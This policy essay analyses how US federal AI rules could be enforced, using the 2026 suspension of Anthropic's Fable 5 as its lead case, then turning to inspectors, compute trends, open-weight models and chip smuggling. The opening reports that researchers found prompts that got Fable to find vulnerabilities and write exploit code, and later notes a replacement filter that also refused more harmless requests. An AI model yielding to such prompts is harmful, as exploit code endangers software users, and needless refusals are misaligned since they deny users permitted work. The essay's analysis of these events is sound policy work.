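Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing, then found that certain prompts got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

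David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the weakness narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and it lost access at 9:59 p.m.

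The government had stopped a product with hundreds of millions of users in less than five hours. No state officer took part in any of the four steps of enforcement. A private company detected the conduct and supplied much of the evidence, one letter stopped the conduct, and no punishment was needed because Anthropic complied.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press reported that the letter allowing this also dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026),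 and the public could use Fable again the next day.

The speed came partly from Anthropic's willingness to obey an order of doubtful legality. The Commerce Department relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreign national. It is also unclear whether sending a prompt to a model counts as exporting the model. The Harvard Law Review points out that users never see the model's weights, and that BIS has held since 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government's best answer is that a rival could use *distillation*, training its own model on another model's answers. The Harvard Law Review considers this answer weak because people can also, with difficulty, work out a program's source code from the version they run, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that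 version inside the United States as an export.

A user company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. If the developer had sued, it might have persuaded a judge to suspend the letter. If a statute plainly authorised such orders, the government would not have to depend on either the developer's cooperation or a state's.

### Inspectors who stay on site

Federal agencies have kept staff inside private companies for decades. The table compares some of these staff with the trucking inspectors, an example of federal supervision of many regulated parties.

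| Regulated parties | Federal staff | Staff per party |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | About 110 examiners on site | 110 |
| Boeing's aircraft design work, before the 737 MAX crashes | About 45 | 45 |
| About 1,000 national banks, 2024 | About 3,500 | 3.5 |
| 54 nuclear power sites | At least two resident inspectors each | At least 2 |
| 787,189 truck and bus companies, 2023 | 468 inspectors | 0.0006 |

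The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent its first resident inspectors to power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Residents walk through the plant, watch repairs and can enter any part of it without notice. The commission moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Two residents are enough partly because specialists visit from regional offices and a reactor's design changes slowly.

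A large bank changes faster. In 2012 about 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None of them were stationed in the investment unit whose London traders lost more than $6 billion that year. AI inspectors could have the same problem if a company does its riskiest experiments in a team they have never visited.

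The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the approval work. Before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, about 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. After a panel blew out of another 737 in January 2024, the agency's head told the Senate that it had been too hands-off, and he planned to more than double its inspectors at Boeing and its main supplier. AI bills that rely on auditors hired by the developers could repeat this arrangement, since the people checking the product would depend on its maker for their income.

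These agencies missed serious problems at firms with dozens of supervisors, but they had the legal right to enter those firms, and governors could not take that right away.

### Falling computing needs

If computing needs keep halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, the number of chips needed for a 10^26 run would fall from 32,000 today to 500 in four years. Those chips would cost about $15 million and draw 0.7 megawatts, less than a large hospital uses. Buying them would not trigger an alert set at 1,000 chips.

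Regulators could lower the alert threshold, but then they would have to watch more companies. If sellers delivered a million chips in lots of 500, each to a different buyer, federal officials would have 2,000 buyers to check, or ten for each of the 200 staff at the hypothetical agency described earlier.

More recent evidence suggests that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance is still falling. In 2025 Epoch AI researchers compared models across many tests and found somewhat faster efficiency gains than earlier work had. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that came close to its commercial o4-mini on reasoning tests. Training took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about 3 × 10^24 operations at the chip's practical speed. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and 3% of the threshold in Biden's order. The comparison makes the small model look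 more efficient than it was, because OpenAI had learned a great deal from training larger ones.

The British think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that better algorithms and better ways of running models have let Chinese developers adapt to a shortage of chips, though it acknowledges that export controls did limit their computing. Developers also now get more capability from training done after the main run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training computing than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier, so a rule that counts operations can rank the weaker model as more dangerous.

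This matters for a rule against a fixed capability, such as designing a pathogen. Large developers would probably reach that capability first, which would give officials some warning, but smaller ones would follow each year. A rule that covers only the most advanced models would not apply to more parties, since the leading developers will spend more as well.

### Training in many places at once

The chips in a training run normally share their results through fast connections inside one building. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of its changes. In November 2025 Microsoft described a network that lets its data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia train a model together. A developer like Microsoft is still one company with a duty to report, however many buildings it uses. Splitting up a training run mainly weakens rules that rely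 on spotting one very large site. If the 32,000 chips were spread over 64 sites, the chips at each would draw about 0.7 megawatts.

The harder case is a run with no company in charge. In March 2026 the Covenant project described a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used about

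6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23

operations, some 200 times fewer than a 10^26 threshold.

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest runs of this kind were about a thousand times smaller than those of the leading developers, but were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading developers' runs. If both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. Growth that fast seldom lasts, and volunteers would eventually need tens of thousands of expensive chips. If they got them, a licensing agency would have no head office to inspect and would have to find the participants one by one. Many would be abroad, and those in the United States would be as hard to find as people who keep a banned model at home.

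### Open-weight models on ordinary computers

Once a capable model is published, running it takes far less hardware than training it did. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since 2023. In late 2026 they remain some months behind, though the exact gap depends on the test, and the strongest are Chinese. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that a single gaming chip costing about $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the world's best models of six to twelve months earlier. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

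On those figures, a capability that only one or two licensed companies have this year could run on home computers about a year later. The Fable dispute was an extreme case, because when Anthropic tested the exploit that had alarmed the government, every model it tried could write the same code. One of them was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. A Commerce Department letter to Moonshot would have had no effect on copies already downloaded.

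Export law largely exempts software that is freely available to anyone, as open-weight models are. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, is more pessimistic about controls on AI generally, concluding that they can gain time but cannot determine who leads when people around the world adapt open models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of court rulings has also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

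Even a short delay can help if people use it to prepare. Before Mythos 5, Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos to selected companies and agencies so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this programme, Project Glasswing. A year would be enough to fix many software flaws, but it would do less to prepare for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. After that year, the government would have to either accept that people had the model or ban possession, and it would need local police to enforce a ban.

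### Smuggled chips

Chip controls are harder to enforce once Nvidia's products pass to server makers, distributors and resellers, some of which sell to forbidden buyers. The scale of the smuggling is very uncertain, and in 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips had been smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for four training runs of 10^26 operations each at the same time.

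In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, in which Nvidia's labels were replaced with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, Bloomberg Government reported. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the Chip Security Act, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That evidence is weaker than the guilty pleas because it comes from one news report and a group that wants the bill passed.

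BIS is too small for this work. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region many smuggled chips pass through. Location signals would help, because the time a chip takes to respond indicates roughly how far away it is, even if its shipment was mislabeled. Without them, agents have to watch every reseller that might be a front, some of which may have only a rented office and a warehouse. Federal customs officers can inspect shipments at the border. But chips used for an unlicensed training run inside the country would never cross a border, and local police or fire inspectors might be the only officials who saw the building.

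### When Washington stops enforcing

A rule that only federal officials enforce has no other enforcers if they stop. The law professor Victoria Litman described the wider problem in a 2025 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and named it *post-supremacy federalism*. Litman (2026), in *The Retreat of Federal Power and the Rise of Post-Supremacy Federalism*, sets three conditions for it:

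- The federal law remains in force.
- Enforcement retreats, and the retreat lasts. Agencies may have lost staff or money, or the courts or the agencies' own leaders may have stopped them from acting.
- Nobody formally hands the power to the states.

Her main example is cannabis. Sellers face what she calls the "snapback threat", the chance that federal enforcement will return without warning. The essay also describes 2025 layoffs that closed whole enforcement units at the Department of Education, and the loss of nearly a quarter of the staff at the Environmental Protection Agency. Statutory deadlines passed without consequence, and companies began to plan as if federal inspectors would not come.

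Litman's account has fit cannabis less well since April 2026, when the Drug Enforcement Administration began to rely on state medical licences, giving states a formal role. The account could fit a federal AI licence better. If the licensing agency stopped work, states would have no inspectors inside the laboratories, no training records and, if Congress had overridden their laws, no power to license developers themselves. Developers would also face the snapback threat, since a later administration could usually prosecute unlicensed training runs from the previous five years.

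The federal government can quickly loosen or tighten its own AI controls. The Biden administration put model weights on the export control list in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration announced, without any influence from the states, that it was cancelling the rule. The following year, the Trump administration invoked export law against Anthropic.

### Writing a law that is hard to abandon

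Congress can make neglect easier to detect by requiring a specific number of inspections rather than telling an agency to inspect "as appropriate." The Mine Act of 1977 requires federal inspectors to examine every underground mine four times a year. In 2007 the Labor Department's inspector general found that the department's mine safety agency had missed required inspections at 107 of 731 underground coal mines. The agency brought in more staff and paid for overtime, and it reported completing all required inspections the next year.

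A specific duty is also easier for courts to enforce. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally may not review an agency's decision not to act against a particular violator. In 2004 it confirmed that courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a law requires, if a plaintiff has standing. An AI statute should therefore require the agency to visit each licensed developer every quarter and publish every result. Courts could order the agency to do both, while the statute could still leave fines to the agency's discretion.

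Funding is another weak point. Fees from banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, so it does not need an annual vote in Congress. The NRC recovers most of its budget from its licensees, though Congress still has to approve the spending. If ten AI developers each paid $10 million a year, a regulator could afford about 330 staff at $300,000 each and compete a little better with AI companies for engineers.

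Independent funding does not protect an agency from its own leaders or the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In 2025 the bureau's acting head declined to request the money and tried to dismiss most of the staff. In June 2025 President Trump removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before the commissioner's term ended.

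The most durable protection may be a rule for what happens if the agency does nothing. Suppose a developer applies for approval and gets no answer for 90 days. If the law treats that as approval, developers can release their systems freely when the agency has no staff. The testing proposal that depended on CAISI meeting its deadlines had this weakness. If the law treats it as refusal, the ban remains in force and developers have a reason to demand a working agency. Congress could also provide that state licensing laws would apply again whenever the federal agency missed its inspections. Enforcement would then depend partly on the states again, but only after the federal government had failed.

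### The objection to central power

If states cannot weaken a rule, they also cannot check the power it gives the president over a valuable industry. The June action shows why this worries people who support AI regulation. The government acted through a secret letter and gave no detailed reasons. Rozenshtein writes that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The Defense Department was already in court with Anthropic over another matter, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

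Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party's. An administration could also delay one company's model while a favoured competitor released its own. Nothing like the election example has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it while the rules remain secret. An article in Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system without a statute behind it would soon fail in court. But a court challenge would protect only companies willing to sue the government that buys their products and approves their releases.

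Defenders of the June action can answer that a president may have to stop a dangerous model within hours, while a full hearing would take months. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may need a temporary power of this kind, but wants Congress to add compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic objects to the order but also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

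Congress could combine speed with review by letting an emergency order last 30 days and then expire unless a judge extended it based on evidence the company had seen. The whole Fable dispute would have fit within that period. But even if the danger were real, the order could lapse because the government's lawyers were slow or unwilling to defend it. Congress would have to weigh that risk against the risk of government overreach.
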